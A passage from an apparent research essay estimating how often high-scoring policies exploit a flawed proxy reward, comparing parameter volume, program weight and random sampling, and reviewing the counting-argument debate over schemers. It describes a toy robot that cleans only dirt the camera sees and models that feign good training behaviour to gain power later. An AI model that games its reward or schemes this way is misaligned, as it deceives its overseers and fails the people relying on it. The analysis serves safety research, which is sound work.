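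When the weights had a spread of 1, all levels of complexity were about equally likely. At a spread of 8, deep in the chaotic regime, most random networks computed complex functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions still had about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but there were so many complex functions that their combined probability was greater. Changing the spread had little effect on ReLU networks.

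They then trained the tanh networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. These test inputs correspond to the observations that a proxy doesn't score, and choosing uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data again does no better than chance on them. On simple targets, the network with the stronger preference for simplicity made far fewer test errors than the chaotic one, but both did badly on very complex targets. A later section covers the separate question of whether training chose functions in proportion to their volume.

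In these results, the network with the stronger preference most often arrived at a function that was simpler than its target and gave a few wrong answers on the test inputs. For a policy with a flawed proxy, a function that fits the scored observations and is simpler than the intended one would be an exploit.

### Estimating volume by random draws

Real policies take images or text as input, so nobody can list them or calculate solid angles. The direct alternative is to draw random weights, run the resulting policy and record its score. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) did this for five standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart or swinging up a pendulum. They used three small networks, with zero, one and two hidden layers of four units each. For each combination of task and network, they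 drew 10,000 sets of weights from a standard Gaussian and ran each set for 20 episodes without training.

The resulting score distributions show how much of weight space does well on each task. On CartPole, the pole-balancing task, low scores were by far the most common. Counts fell steadily as scores rose, then jumped at the highest scores. Over 3% of random networks with no hidden layer scored high enough to solve the task, so random search would need about 33 attempts or fewer on average. On the pendulum task, the best of the 10,000 networks with two hidden layers averaged −635, far below the −140 that counts as solved.

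The network's architecture mattered here too. In the continuous version of MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, no network without a hidden layer averaged above zero. With two hidden layers and no threshold terms, the best network averaged 96, above the 90 needed to solve the task. Adding threshold terms lowered the best average to 74 and generally hurt performance on the other tasks too. The shape of the weight distribution made almost no difference.

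The same procedure could estimate an exploit fraction if the experimenter scored each random policy under both the proxy and the true reward. Each policy would need enough episodes for a reliable average, since many of the best single episodes on CartPole came from networks with mediocre averages. The number of draws also limits precision. If none of 10,000 random policies is a high scorer, high scorers probably have less than about 0.03% of the weight, but the experimenter can't estimate what fraction of them are exploits.

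Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, criticise random weight guessing for judging difficulty informally and by the standard of random search. They use similar random policies to calculate how much information a policy's parameters give about its return, or about whether it will perform close to the best possible. The second measure tracked the scores of trained algorithms better than several alternatives, across a wider range of tasks. Random policies can therefore give some information about how hard a task is to learn even when none of them solves it. But the calculation uses a single reward, so it can't distinguish a task that is easy to do from one that is easy to cheat on.

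Another method avoids sampling parameters. The outputs of a randomly initialised network with infinitely wide layers follow a joint Gaussian distribution on any fixed set of inputs, and the covariances can be calculated from the architecture. The probability that these outputs have a given pattern of signs is the combined weight of all functions with that pattern. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that this calculation agreed closely with ten million random draws of a finite network on ten images of handwritten digits.

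This suits the case in which the proxy fixes the correct action on some observations and ignores the rest. Writing P(scored) for the weight of all policies that act correctly on the scored observations, and P(all) for the weight of the intended policy,

exploit fraction among high scorers = 1 − P(all)/P(scored)

In practice, the probabilities of sign patterns also need an approximation. On sets of 1,000 inputs, the log-probabilities from two approximations differed by up to about 10%. For a probability around 10⁻²⁰⁰, a 10% difference in the logarithm is 20 orders of magnitude, which is far too much to calculate a ratio of probabilities.

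### Regions too small to hit

Drawing parameters at random would in practice never produce a network similar to a trained language model. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, therefore start from the trained weights and measure outwards to estimate the volume of the surrounding region where the network behaves similarly. They call this the local volume.

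Scherlis and Belrose first define a neighbourhood around the trained weights. A set of weights belongs to it if the network's behaviour never changes by more than a fixed amount along the straight line from the trained weights to that set. Such a region is called a star domain. It can have long spikes, but the straight line from its centre to any point in it stays inside the region. They mainly measure the change in behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two networks give the same probabilities to every output and grows as they differ. The limit in most of their experiments is 0.01 nats, a small difference.

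The next step is to pick a random direction and search for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the limit. In n dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions. Sampling a few hundred or a few thousand directions gives an unbiased estimate of this average, meaning that it would be correct on average over endless repetitions. But any single estimate is almost certain to be far too small.

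Sampling random directions can badly underestimate the volume of an elongated neighbourhood. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters and its neighbourhood is an ellipsoid that extends 1 unit along half of the axes and 10 units along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball whose radius is the geometric mean of these lengths, about 3.16. But a random direction has components along all the axes, and the short axes limit how far it extends, so the distance to the boundary is about 1.41 in nearly every random direction. This is too short by a factor of about 2.25, and because volume scales with the 1,000th power of the radius, the estimate is too small by about 352 orders of magnitude. The missing volume lies in directions closely aligned with the long axes, which are so rare that no feasible sample includes one.

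Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by preconditioning, which means stretching the sampled directions towards those in which the network's behaviour changes slowly. They then correct each sample for the distorted distribution it came from. If the region were a perfect ellipsoid and the stretching were right, every sample would give the exact volume. For large networks, they calculate the stretching from the running average of squared gradients that Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps for each parameter.

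If a particular stretching raises the estimate, it almost certainly makes it better. The estimate can't be negative and is correct on average, so the chance that it is too large by m or more orders of magnitude is at most 10⁻ᵐ, which makes serious overestimates very unlikely. The true volume remains unknown, though, and Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates come to it.

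Ordinary volume can also be infinite. One experiment used a small network trained on handwritten digits. Some pixels were never used in the images chosen for the measurement, so the weights attached to them could take any value without affecting the output, and the neighbourhood extended forever in those directions. The threshold unit has the same problem, because each of its fourteen cones is infinitely large, and dividing one infinite volume by another doesn't give a fraction.

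Restricting the weights to a finite region solves this, but the exploit fraction then depends on the region's shape. For the robot, a ball centred on the origin gives an exploit fraction of 56.6% among high scorers, and a cube gives 60%. Scherlis and Belrose instead use the distribution from which training draws its initial weights. Its total probability is 1, so every region has a finite probability, and engineers already use it in practice, unlike an arbitrary box.

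This choice also has a drawback. Many networks start with all their threshold terms at exactly zero, and such an initialisation gives the robot's "d and c" no weight, although training can reach it by moving b away from zero. More generally, a region's weight under the initialisation depends on its distance from typical starting parameters as well as on its size.

Under this measure, a random initialisation of Pythia 31M, a small language model, has an estimated probability of about 1 in 10^(3.6×10⁸) of landing within 0.01 nats of the trained model. The denominator is a one followed by about 360 million zeros, nearly twelve for each of the model's roughly 31 million parameters. The estimate covers only the neighbourhood around one set of weights. Swapping hidden units produces the same function elsewhere in parameter space, so the function's total probability is higher.

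To apply the method to exploits, one could train one network that does the intended job and another that cheats, and compare their local volumes. Scherlis and Belrose similarly compared two image classifiers of 3.4 million parameters, one trained normally and one "poisoned", meaning trained to do well on its training images and badly on a separate set. The poisoned network had the larger local volume for much of training, but ended up with the smaller one after its performance on new images had collapsed. This favours the idea that good solutions have larger local volumes, at least when the bad ones come from networks deliberately trained to fail.

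Such a comparison can indicate which of two networks has more weight, but it won't give a useful estimate of each one's share. The estimated probabilities have exponents in the millions, and a difference of only three in the exponent gives one network 99.9% of the pair's combined weight. Unless the errors in the two estimates nearly cancel, the calculated share will be close to 0 or 1 whatever the true share is.

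## What changes when programs are weighed by description length?

Program weight is the chance that a randomly written program computes a given policy. It has a preference for simplicity built in, because if a coin flip decides every bit, any particular long program is less likely to appear than a short one. Random networks also favour simple functions, but Valle Pérez and colleagues needed billions of draws to establish this.

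### Programs written by coin flips

Whoever flips the coin needs to know when the program is finished. If 10 and 101 were both valid programs, someone who had flipped a 1 and then a 0 couldn't tell whether to stop. A prefix-free language avoids this problem because no valid program is the beginning of another. The chance of writing a particular program p of ℓ(p) bits is then the chance that the first ℓ(p) flips match it, which is 2^(−ℓ(p)). No sequence of flips starts with two different programs, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). A policy's weight is a sum over every program that computes it:

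program weight = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* traces the idea to a report that Solomonoff published in November 1960, as part of an attempt at a completely general theory of inductive reasoning. Leonid Levin later made it rigorous. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, describe the standard version, which runs a random program on a universal machine, one that can simulate any other computer. They write m(x) for the probability that the machine outputs x. Their example is a string of one hundred 1s. Coin flips would produce it directly with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 10⁻³⁰, but a short program can print it, so its m is far higher than that of a typical string of the same length.

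In a universal language, some programs run forever without producing a result, so the weights add up to less than 1. No general method can identify all of these programs, so nobody can calculate m exactly. Running more programs for longer only raises a lower bound on m.

Levin's coding theorem connects the sum to its largest term. If K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, then

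−log₂ m(x) = K(x) + O(1)

where O(1) stands for an error that never exceeds some constant, whatever x is. Half of this is obvious. The sum includes the shortest program, so m(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)). The other half rules out an output that is common only because a huge number of long programs produce it. If there were such an output, one could write a decoder that assigns short codes to common outputs. A universal machine can run that decoder, so the output would have a short program after all.

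The constant is an error in an exponent, so a five-bit constant changes a weight by a factor of 32. It is easy to forget because it doesn't grow with x.

### The robot in a four-token language

For the sixteen-policy robot, a much smaller language is enough. It has four tokens: d, c, "not" and "and". Operators come before their arguments, so "and d not c" means "clean if there is dirt and the camera is off". Each token has probability 1/4, so a program of k tokens has weight 4⁻ᵏ.

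The language is prefix-free because a reader can count the missing arguments and stop when none are left. The tokens require 0, 0, 1 and 2 arguments, an average of 3/4. Since that is below 1, a random program ends with probability 1, after four tokens on average, and the weights add up to exactly 1. *Bayesian validation of grammar productions for the language of thought* notes that for specific machines that aren't universal, one can compute both the output probabilities and the shortest lengths.

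Infinitely many programs compute each policy, but there is no need to list them. Let x be the chance that a random program outputs "clean" when there is visible dirt. If the first token is d or c, it does. If the first token is "not", the rest of the program has to output "do nothing", which has probability 1 − x. If the first token is "and", two independent random programs both have to output "clean", which has probability x². Therefore

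x = 1/4 + 1/4 + (1 − x)/4 + x²/4

This simplifies to x² − 5x + 3 = 0, whose only solution below 1 is (5 − √13)/2, or about 0.697. For hidden dirt, only the token d outputs "clean" by itself, and the same reasoning gives 0.438.

The method also works for several observations at once. Let y be the chance that a random program outputs "clean" on both dirty observations. If the program starts with "not", the rest of it has to output "do nothing" on both, which has probability 1 − 0.697 − 0.438 + y. The equation becomes y² − 3y + 0.864 = 0, so y is 0.323. There are fifteen non-empty sets of observations, and each has its own quadratic. The quadratics for smaller sets have to be solved first.

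Inclusion–exclusion turns these chances into weights for individual policies. The intended policy "d" cleans on the two dirty observations and on no others. Of all programs, 32.29% clean on both dirty observations. That share includes the 2.27% that also clean a clean floor on camera and the 2.67% that also clean one off camera, so we subtract both. Programs that always clean (2.17%) belong to both groups and have been subtracted twice, so we add them back once. This gives "d" a weight of 29.5%.

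| Policy | Shortest program | Weight of that program | Weight of all its programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | d | 25% | 29.5% |
| c | c | 25% | 29.5% |
| d and c | and d c | 1.56% | 7.4% |
| d equals c | and not and d not c not and c not d | 0.00002% | 0.0016% |
| never clean | and d not d | 0.39% | 8.6% |

Exploits have 36.9% of all the weight and 55.6% of the high scorers' weight.

The last two columns differ because longer programs can do the same thing as a short one. "And c d", "not not and d c" and "and d and d c" all compute "d and c". "Never clean" has about 22 times the weight of its shortest program because a contradiction in one half of an "and" makes the other half irrelevant. Any program can follow "and and d not d", and the robot still never cleans.

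Counting only one shortest program for each of the sixteen policies gives exploits 51.5% of the high scorers' weight instead of 55.6%. These sixteen programs have only 66% of the total weight, and when their weights are rescaled to sum to 1, exploits have 40.2% of the weight of all policies. These errors are modest, but the error for a single policy can be large. The full sum and the shortest program differ by 0.2 bits for "d", 2.2 for "d and c", 4.5 for "never clean" and 6.1 for "d equals c". The coding theorem doesn't limit these gaps, since nobody can write a decoder in this language.

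Irrelevant observations, such as the wall colour that raised the uniform exploit fraction so much, have little effect when programs are weighed by length. Suppose the language gains a fifth token, for blue walls, and each token now has probability 1/5. Every exploit that depends on wall colour then needs a program of at least seven tokens, which has a weight of at most 1/78,125. If we count only shortest programs, the exploit fraction among high scorers falls only slightly, from 51.5% to 51.0%.

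The three measures compare as follows without the wall colour. The parameter volumes are for a threshold unit with Gaussian parameters and inputs of 0 and 1.

| | Uniform count | Parameter volume | Program weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| d (intended) | 6.25% | 4.79% | 29.5% |
| c | 6.25% | 4.79% | 29.5% |
| d and c | 6.25% | 1.46% | 7.4% |
| d equals c | 6.25% | 0 | under 0.01% |
| never clean | 6.25% | 27.7% | 8.6% |
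| **Exploits among all policies** | 18.75% | 6.25% | 36.9% |
| **Exploits among high scorers** | 75% | 56.6% | 55.6% |

Exploits' share of all policies varies sixfold across the measures, while their share of high scorers ranges only from 56% to 75%. Weighting programs by description length gives exploits their highest share of all policies but their lowest share of high scorers. It makes high scorers of every kind common, because half of all random programs consist of the single token d or c, and both score high. Getting a high scorer takes 1.5 attempts on average with random programs, compared with four under the uniform count and nine with random threshold units.

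Parameter volume and program weight give nearly the same exploit fraction among the high scorers, mostly because of a symmetry. Both measures treat d and c alike, so the exploit "c" always has the same weight as the intended policy, and the exploit fraction can't fall below 1/2. The measures can differ only in how much "d and c" and "d equals c" add to that minimum. In an environment without this symmetry, the two fractions could be much further apart.

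### A different language gives a different answer

The four-token language has tokens for dirt and for the camera, but none for visible dirt. Suppose we added a fifth token meaning "d and c" and gave each token probability 1/5. The most obvious cheat would then have a one-token program, just like the intended policy. Repeating the calculation gives "d and c" a weight of 30.7% and "d" a weight of 22.0%. Exploits rise from 36.9% to 52.7% of all policies, and from 55.6% to 70.6% of high scorers, although the robot and its rewards haven't changed. The extra token is plausible because the proxy itself is defined in terms of visible dirt.

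The usual defence of program length is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff also proved. For any two universal languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same output differ by less than a constant:

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| < c

The reason is that a program in one language can run in the other if an interpreter comes first, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the program. For outputs that need millions of bits, an extra few thousand hardly matter. But none of the robot's policies needs more than eleven tokens, or 22 bits, while an interpreter for the four-token language, written in Python for example, would take hundreds. The interpreter is therefore longer than any program in the comparison, so the theorem allows any ordering of the sixteen policies.

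Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the choice of language can badly distort an agent's behaviour. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that weights every computable environment by program length and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy, they construct a language that makes AIXI follow it. The language assigns a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. AIXI never deviates while it expects more than a small amount ε of reward from the policy, so it never learns that deviating wouldn't end its rewards. Programs from the ordinary language need only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to run in the new one, which is ten bits if ε is 1/1000. Leike and Hutter also construct a language under which every policy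 is equally good over a fixed lifetime.

Pure prediction is less vulnerable to the choice of language. When such a predictor faces a sequence that some program generates, changing the language changes the total number of mistakes only by a constant, because the data eventually outweigh the starting weights. AIXI, however, may never collect the data that would correct its starting weights. Leike and Hutter's theorems concern weights on environments, not policies, so they don't directly apply to exploit fractions. But an exploit fraction has a similar problem, because it is calculated directly from the weights, without any data to correct them.

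Their trick of mixing in one favoured item also works on the robot. Each program now starts with one extra coin flip. If it lands heads, the program is complete and computes "d and c"; if it lands tails, an ordinary four-token program follows. This makes every old program only one bit longer, but exploits now make up 82% of the high scorers' weight.

Description length depends on the choice of universal language, and no one has found a natural choice. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find a stable distribution over machines, based on how likely each machine is to simulate each other machine given the lengths of the interpreters. No such distribution exists. Leike and Hutter also note that accepting only languages with a short interpreter in some reference language still requires choosing the reference language.

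### Running every small Turing machine

Experiments that run every small program in a standard formalism give a more optimistic view. In *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2014), Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues used Turing machines with five states and two symbols. Each machine reads and writes 0s and 1s on a tape according to a table with ten entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry can be filled in 22 ways, so there are 22¹⁰ machines, or about 27 trillion. The team used symmetries to skip many of them, started the rest on blank tapes, and recorded what was written when they halted. This took 18 days on 25 processors.

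Although all these machines count equally, the count favors outputs that need few instructions, as a program weight does. A run that uses only L of the ten entries is the same in all 22¹⁰⁻ᴸ machines that share those entries, so each entry a run uses divides its weight by 22, just as each step of a path did in the uniform count of policies.

The machines produced 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to 11 bits, and the most common ones look simple. Among seven-bit strings, 0000000 and 1111111 are the most common, and 0001011 is in the least common group.

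Soler-Toscano and colleagues did not know which machines would eventually halt, so they stopped each one after 500 steps. When they let a sample of 12.3 billion run for up to 5,000 steps, only 50 halted after step 500, so the cutoff probably had little effect. Nobody knew at the time how long a five-state machine could run before halting, but Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) have since proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that the maximum is 47,176,870 steps.

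To test how stable the results were, Soler-Toscano and colleagues compared them with those for four-state machines. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, and the complexity estimates never differed by more than about five bits for the 1,832 strings that both sets of machines produced. The researchers conclude that the choice of formalism matters less in practice than the invariance theorem allows, and cite similar rankings from other models of computation.

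That is reassuring for ranking strings, but less so for exploit fractions. Four-state and five-state machines are two sizes of the same formalism, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between different languages would be. Five bits is also a lot here, since the intended policy in the four-token language outweighs "d and c" by only two bits, or a factor of four.

The Turing machines reverse that comparison. A policy for the robot can be written as four bits, one for each observation, with 1 for "clean". "D and c" then has one 1 and the intended policy has two. Every four-bit string with one 1 ranks above every string with two by frequency, so "D and c" gets more weight than the intended policy, whatever order the observations are in. These machines start with a blank tape and have to write out the whole list of actions, whereas programs in the four-token language can refer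 to dirt directly.

The method doesn't extend far beyond the toy example. According to *On the Empirical Agreement Between Compression and Program-Execution Approaches to Algorithmic Complexity*, the method's estimates still reach only strings of 12 or 13 bits. A robot with four binary sensors has 16 possible observations, so each of its policies needs 16 bits, which is already too long.

### Charging for time and circuit size

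Program length does not measure how long a program takes to run. A ten-line program that searches through every possible plan counts as simple, even if it would take a century to choose its first action. Speed priors correct this by giving slow programs less weight.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse two of them. In their own version, a program of length ℓ that runs for t steps has weight

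2^(−ℓ) / t

so doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit. The original version, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, is equivalent up to a constant factor to giving the program weight 2^(−2ℓ)/t. That charges twice as much for each bit of length.

These versions can differ on which of two policies is more likely. Suppose one policy plans its route with a 100-bit program that takes 2⁴⁰ steps, and another follows a list of fixed rules with a 130-bit program that takes 2⁵ steps. By length alone, the planner has 2³⁰ (about a billion) times the weight of the rule list. In Filan and colleagues' version, the rule list has 32 times the weight of the planner. In Schmidhuber's, the planner has 2²⁵ times the weight of the rule list.

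Penalizing programs for running time could raise or lower the exploit fraction. Exploits gain weight if honest cleaning takes planning and the cheat is a fixed habit, such as throwing a rug over any dirt. They lose weight if the robot must work out what the sensor can detect in order to cheat.

Penalizing running time also makes the weights computable in principle. In Filan and colleagues' version, the outputs that no program can produce within t steps have a combined weight of at most 1/t, so very slow programs add little. But computing the weights takes doubly exponential time for their version and exponential time for Schmidhuber's, and Filan and colleagues prove that neither version can be computed in polynomial time.

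The four-token language can't show much of this effect because evaluating a program takes about one step per token, so longer programs are also slower. If only the shortest programs count, dividing each weight by the number of tokens lowers the exploit fraction among high scorers from 51.5% to 50.5%.

Another option is to measure a policy by the size of the circuit that computes it. A circuit has no loops, so a computation that takes many steps also takes many gates. Suppose a robot should clean if an odd number of its n sensors are on. A program with a loop can check this in a few lines that barely change as n grows. A circuit needs a number of gates proportional to n. A formula built from "and", "or" and "not" grows with n², because it has to write out an intermediate result again each time it uses it. The same policy therefore counts as simple, moderately complex or very complex, depending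 on whether we measure program length, circuit size or formula size.

Mathematicians have studied the formula version in most detail. *The relation between tree size complexity and probability for Boolean functions* (Daxner, Genitrini and colleagues, 2014) considers random formulas made of "and", "or", variables and negated variables. It derives a relation between a function's probability and the size of its smallest formula, as the size of the random formulas goes to infinity. *And/or tree probabilities of Boolean functions* (Gardy and Woods) studies two distributions of this kind and gives bounds on the probabilities of the function that is always true and of read-once functions, whose formulas use each variable at most once. "D", "c" and "d and c" are all read-once, but "d equals c" is not. Fixing the size of the formula and then letting it grow is different from the coin-flip procedure,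 under which most programs are short. So even with formulas as the language and their size as the description length, the measure still depends on how the formulas are drawn at random.

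## Do such counts say anything about what training selects?

Exploits make up 75% of the cleaning robot's high-scoring policies under the uniform count, 56.6% by parameter volume and 55.6% by program weight. Each figure is the probability that a high-scoring policy is an exploit if policies are drawn at random according to that measure. Gradient training instead starts from some weights and adjusts them step by step, so using these figures to predict what it selects requires a further assumption.

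The usual candidate is the principle of indifference, which gives all outcomes the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some. Its best-known difficulty is a puzzle by the nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and someone picks a chord of the circle at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

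One method picks the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle. If the triangle is turned so that one corner sits on the first endpoint, the chord is longer than a side when the second endpoint falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the answer is 1/3. Another method picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle. The triangle's sides lie halfway out from the centre, so the chord is long enough if the point falls in the inner half of the radius, and the answer is 1/2. A third method picks the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. The chord is long enough if the midpoint falls inside a concentric circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

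All three methods spread probability evenly, but over endpoints, distances and areas respectively. The puzzle disappears once we specify how the chord is drawn. Exploit fractions have the same problem, because "a random policy" is also ambiguous until we specify how the policy is drawn.

### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

AI safety researchers have had this dispute about a different kind of unwanted policy, the schemer. A schemer is a model that performs well in training because this helps it, or other AIs, gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith estimated a roughly 25% chance that standard training on long, varied tasks would produce a schemer, if the model was somewhat better than human, pursued goals coherently and understood its own situation. A schemer need not be an exploit in our sense, since it may do exactly what its designers want until training ends. But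 in both cases, many different models score well and only some of them are acceptable.

Carlsmith's *The counting argument for scheming* uses the example of a model rewarded for collecting gold coins during an episode (one run of the task). A non-schemer must want gold coins in that episode, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want almost anything beyond the episode, because high reward now would serve nearly any long-term goal. In what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, there are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers among the models that do well, so training will probably select a schemer.

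Carlsmith doesn't endorse this counting argument. Its final step works only if stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, is equally likely to select each individual model, or if we don't know which models SGD favours and treat each as equally likely to be the favourite. Carlsmith compares this with guessing where Bob went for dinner. There may be ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio is little help. If we don't know what he prefers, we may be inclined to spread our guesses evenly over cuisines instead of restaurants.

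The count also leaves out how much selection training applies. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like, a ratio Carlsmith made up for illustration. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of goals still possible, overcoming that ratio takes only about 100 extra steps, which isn't many in a large training run.

That defence works only if selection disfavours the larger class, and in the robot's case it doesn't. Two of the exploits tie with the intended policy on the proxy and the third, "d and c", beats it, so extra selection makes an exploit more likely. Under the strict argument the probability of an exploit would be 3/4, but the proxy scores are a reason to expect a higher one.

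Carlsmith does find the hazy counting argument persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training would avoid it. The number of ways still matters a little. For example, a model could also play along in training because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, but Carlsmith wouldn't give that much weight because it is only one peculiar goal. In a later reply to critics, Carlsmith described the hazy argument as an attempt to stay fairly agnostic about which goals SGD favours.

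Applied to the robot, the hazy argument gives a designer reason to pay attention to exploits, because three of the four high scorers are exploits and they cheat in different ways. It doesn't support the figure of 75%, or any other figure. It is also unclear how much more a list of 1,023 exploits should worry the designer, since most of them might be policies that no training method would favour.

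### An argument that networks can't learn to add

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) with a parallel argument whose conclusion is obviously false. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on data it hasn't seen, whereas a network that overfits matches only its training data and can do almost anything elsewhere. More networks therefore overfit than generalise, so by this reasoning training should produce one that overfits.

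Their example is a network that learned to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000² or 100 million such pairs, and the sum can be anything from 0 to 19,998. The number of functions from pairs to possible sums is

19,999^(100,000,000) ≈ 1.10 × 10^(430,100,828)

The network trained on 992 problems. Fixing the right answers to those leaves

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^(430,096,561)

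functions that make no errors in training. Belrose and Pope reported that the share of these with over 50% accuracy on the test problems was too small for standard high-precision software to compute. A rough estimate is still possible by hand. If the test covers all the remaining problems, the share is about one in 10^(185,000,000). Yet networks trained on this task do generalise to problems they haven't seen.

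The same calculation, here with 19,999 possible answers instead of two actions, made uniform exploit fractions approach 1 as the number of unscored observations grew. It also predicts that larger networks generalise worse, because they can represent more functions. Belrose and Pope point out that wider networks usually generalise better, at least when engineers scale the initialisation and step sizes to suit the width.

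Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad functions, so we can't exclude those functions from the count as impossible. The experimenters deliberately trained networks that generalise badly and found them close, in parameter space, to the ones that ordinary training reaches. In one example, the bad networks scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%, while the ordinary network scored 98.5%.

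The parody shows that a uniform count of functions can't be used to predict what a trained network does. If a proxy leaves ten observations unscored, the exploit fraction of 1023/1024 isn't the probability that a network trained on that proxy will exploit it. But a network can generalise well and still behave badly. A network that found the pattern behind the 992 addition problems had learned to add, because the answers it trained on were correct. When a robot trains on a proxy, the pattern it finds may be an exploit. The cleaning robot's proxy return is highest for "d and c", so a network that learned that pattern perfectly and extended it to new rooms would clean up only what the camera could see.

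Belrose and Pope go much further and conclude that indifference reasoning is invalid in general. Coins and dice seem to support it because people make dice to land on each face equally often, and would use something else for random decisions if coins weren't fair. The predictions also depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Indifference over every orientation a falling die can take would predict that it often comes to rest on a corner, while indifference between an event happening and not happening would give every event a probability of 1/2.

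They also consider a restricted version of the indifference principle by the philosopher Michael Huemer. If one variable explains another, Huemer allows indifference only about the explanatory variable, and the probabilities of the other must follow from it. This could rescue the argument about scheming, because some accounts describe a schemer as a model with a general engine for achieving goals and a separate slot that holds the current goal. The contents of the slot would then explain the model's behaviour, so one could spread probability evenly over goals but not over input-output functions, and the parody would no longer apply.

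Belrose and Pope reject both Huemer's principle and the goal slot. They argue that a model learns many habits that particular contexts trigger, and that "goal" is a label people put on patterns in the resulting behaviour. A general-purpose slot would also be inefficient, because the model would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal but relevant to others. Training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts.

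Huemer's restriction clearly applies to the robot, even if it settles nothing about goals. The network's parameters explain which policy it computes, not the reverse. Indifference would therefore apply to parameters, if anywhere, which favours parameter volume over the uniform count. But it wouldn't determine the exploit fraction, which also depends on how the parameters are distributed. For the single threshold unit, that fraction was 60% among high scorers when the parameters were uniform between −1 and 1, and 56.6% when they were Gaussian. A trained network's parameters also have causes of their own, the starting weights and the training data. Engineers choose the distribution of the starting weights, so they don't need a principle for cases of ignorance to work it out.

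The attack on the hazy argument is weaker. Belrose and Pope parody this argument too, saying that there are lots of ways to overfit and still do well in training, so overfitting deserves substantial weight unless there is some further account of why it won't happen. They answer that a great deal of evidence now shows that networks generalise. But that evidence is the kind of further account that the hazy argument allows for. The parody shows that evidence can heavily outweigh a hazy argument, so the argument shouldn't count for much once there is evidence. It doesn't show that the argument was worthless before then. Belrose and Pope nevertheless conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is very low, perhaps 0.1%.

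### Functions, programs and idle bits

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose arguments Carlsmith's report discusses, replied in the comments below the essay. He agreed that counting functions doesn't work, but argued that a proper count would include every way of implementing each function and would correctly predict generalisation.

Hubinger set an exercise to show this, in which readers have to find the mistake in an argument about a finite set of data points that lie on a line. According to the argument, memorising the points gets more total weight than learning the line, because there is only one way to implement a line, while a program that memorises the points can do anything everywhere else. Hubinger says the mistake is the claim that there is only one way to implement a line. Many different programs draw the same line, since one can take the shortest of them and add comments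 or other bits that do nothing.

A simple example shows why counting programs reverses the result. If every program occupies exactly 1,000 bits and drawing the line takes 100 of them, the other 900 are idle and can have any values, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs draw the line. Memorising takes 100 bits to look up a table and 400 to store it, which leaves 500. Those 500 bits can specify strange behaviour on new points or do nothing, but they have only 2⁵⁰⁰ possible settings in total. The line therefore has 2⁴⁰⁰ times as many programs. Counting functions ignores the bits needed to specify the memoriser's behaviour on new points, whereas in a program those bits come out of the same 1,000.

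The cleaning robot example showed the same pattern when the robot could see the colour of the walls. Exploits made up 95.5% of high scorers under the uniform count and 51.0% when counted by shortest programs. But Hubinger's correction removes only the complicated exploits. The exploit "c" has as many short programs as the intended policy "d", so exploits keep at least half the weight. A measure can therefore pass the parody's test, and predict that networks learn to add, but still give exploits most of the weight among high scorers.

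Alex Turner, a reinforcement learning researcher who had commented on a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, agreed with Hubinger that counting functions was the mistake. But he disputed Hubinger's claim to have always counted parameterisations in earlier arguments. In a talk, Hubinger had said that there was essentially only one model of a certain fully aligned kind, which makes no sense if one is counting parameter settings, since many settings compute the same function. Hubinger answered that the talk was simplified, and that he usually reasons from the most realistic prior he can handle, such as one that penalises circuit size or running time.

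Both accept that nobody understands the parameter space of large networks well enough to do the count properly. Turner is sceptical because a sound argument would have to estimate the volume of parameter space that leads to scheming, accounting for all the network's symmetries, which is far harder than listing functions. Turner thinks replacing parameters with random programs on a universal machine would be even worse, because functions at least have something to do with neural networks.

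Nobody can measure the volume of schemers, but in the toy environment the robot's threshold unit has fourteen cones whose sizes are easy to calculate. Under Turner's standard, an engineer could use that calculation for that network. The engineer couldn't apply the 56.6% figure to a different network, because recoding an input or fixing the threshold term changed the figure in the earlier variations on the unit.

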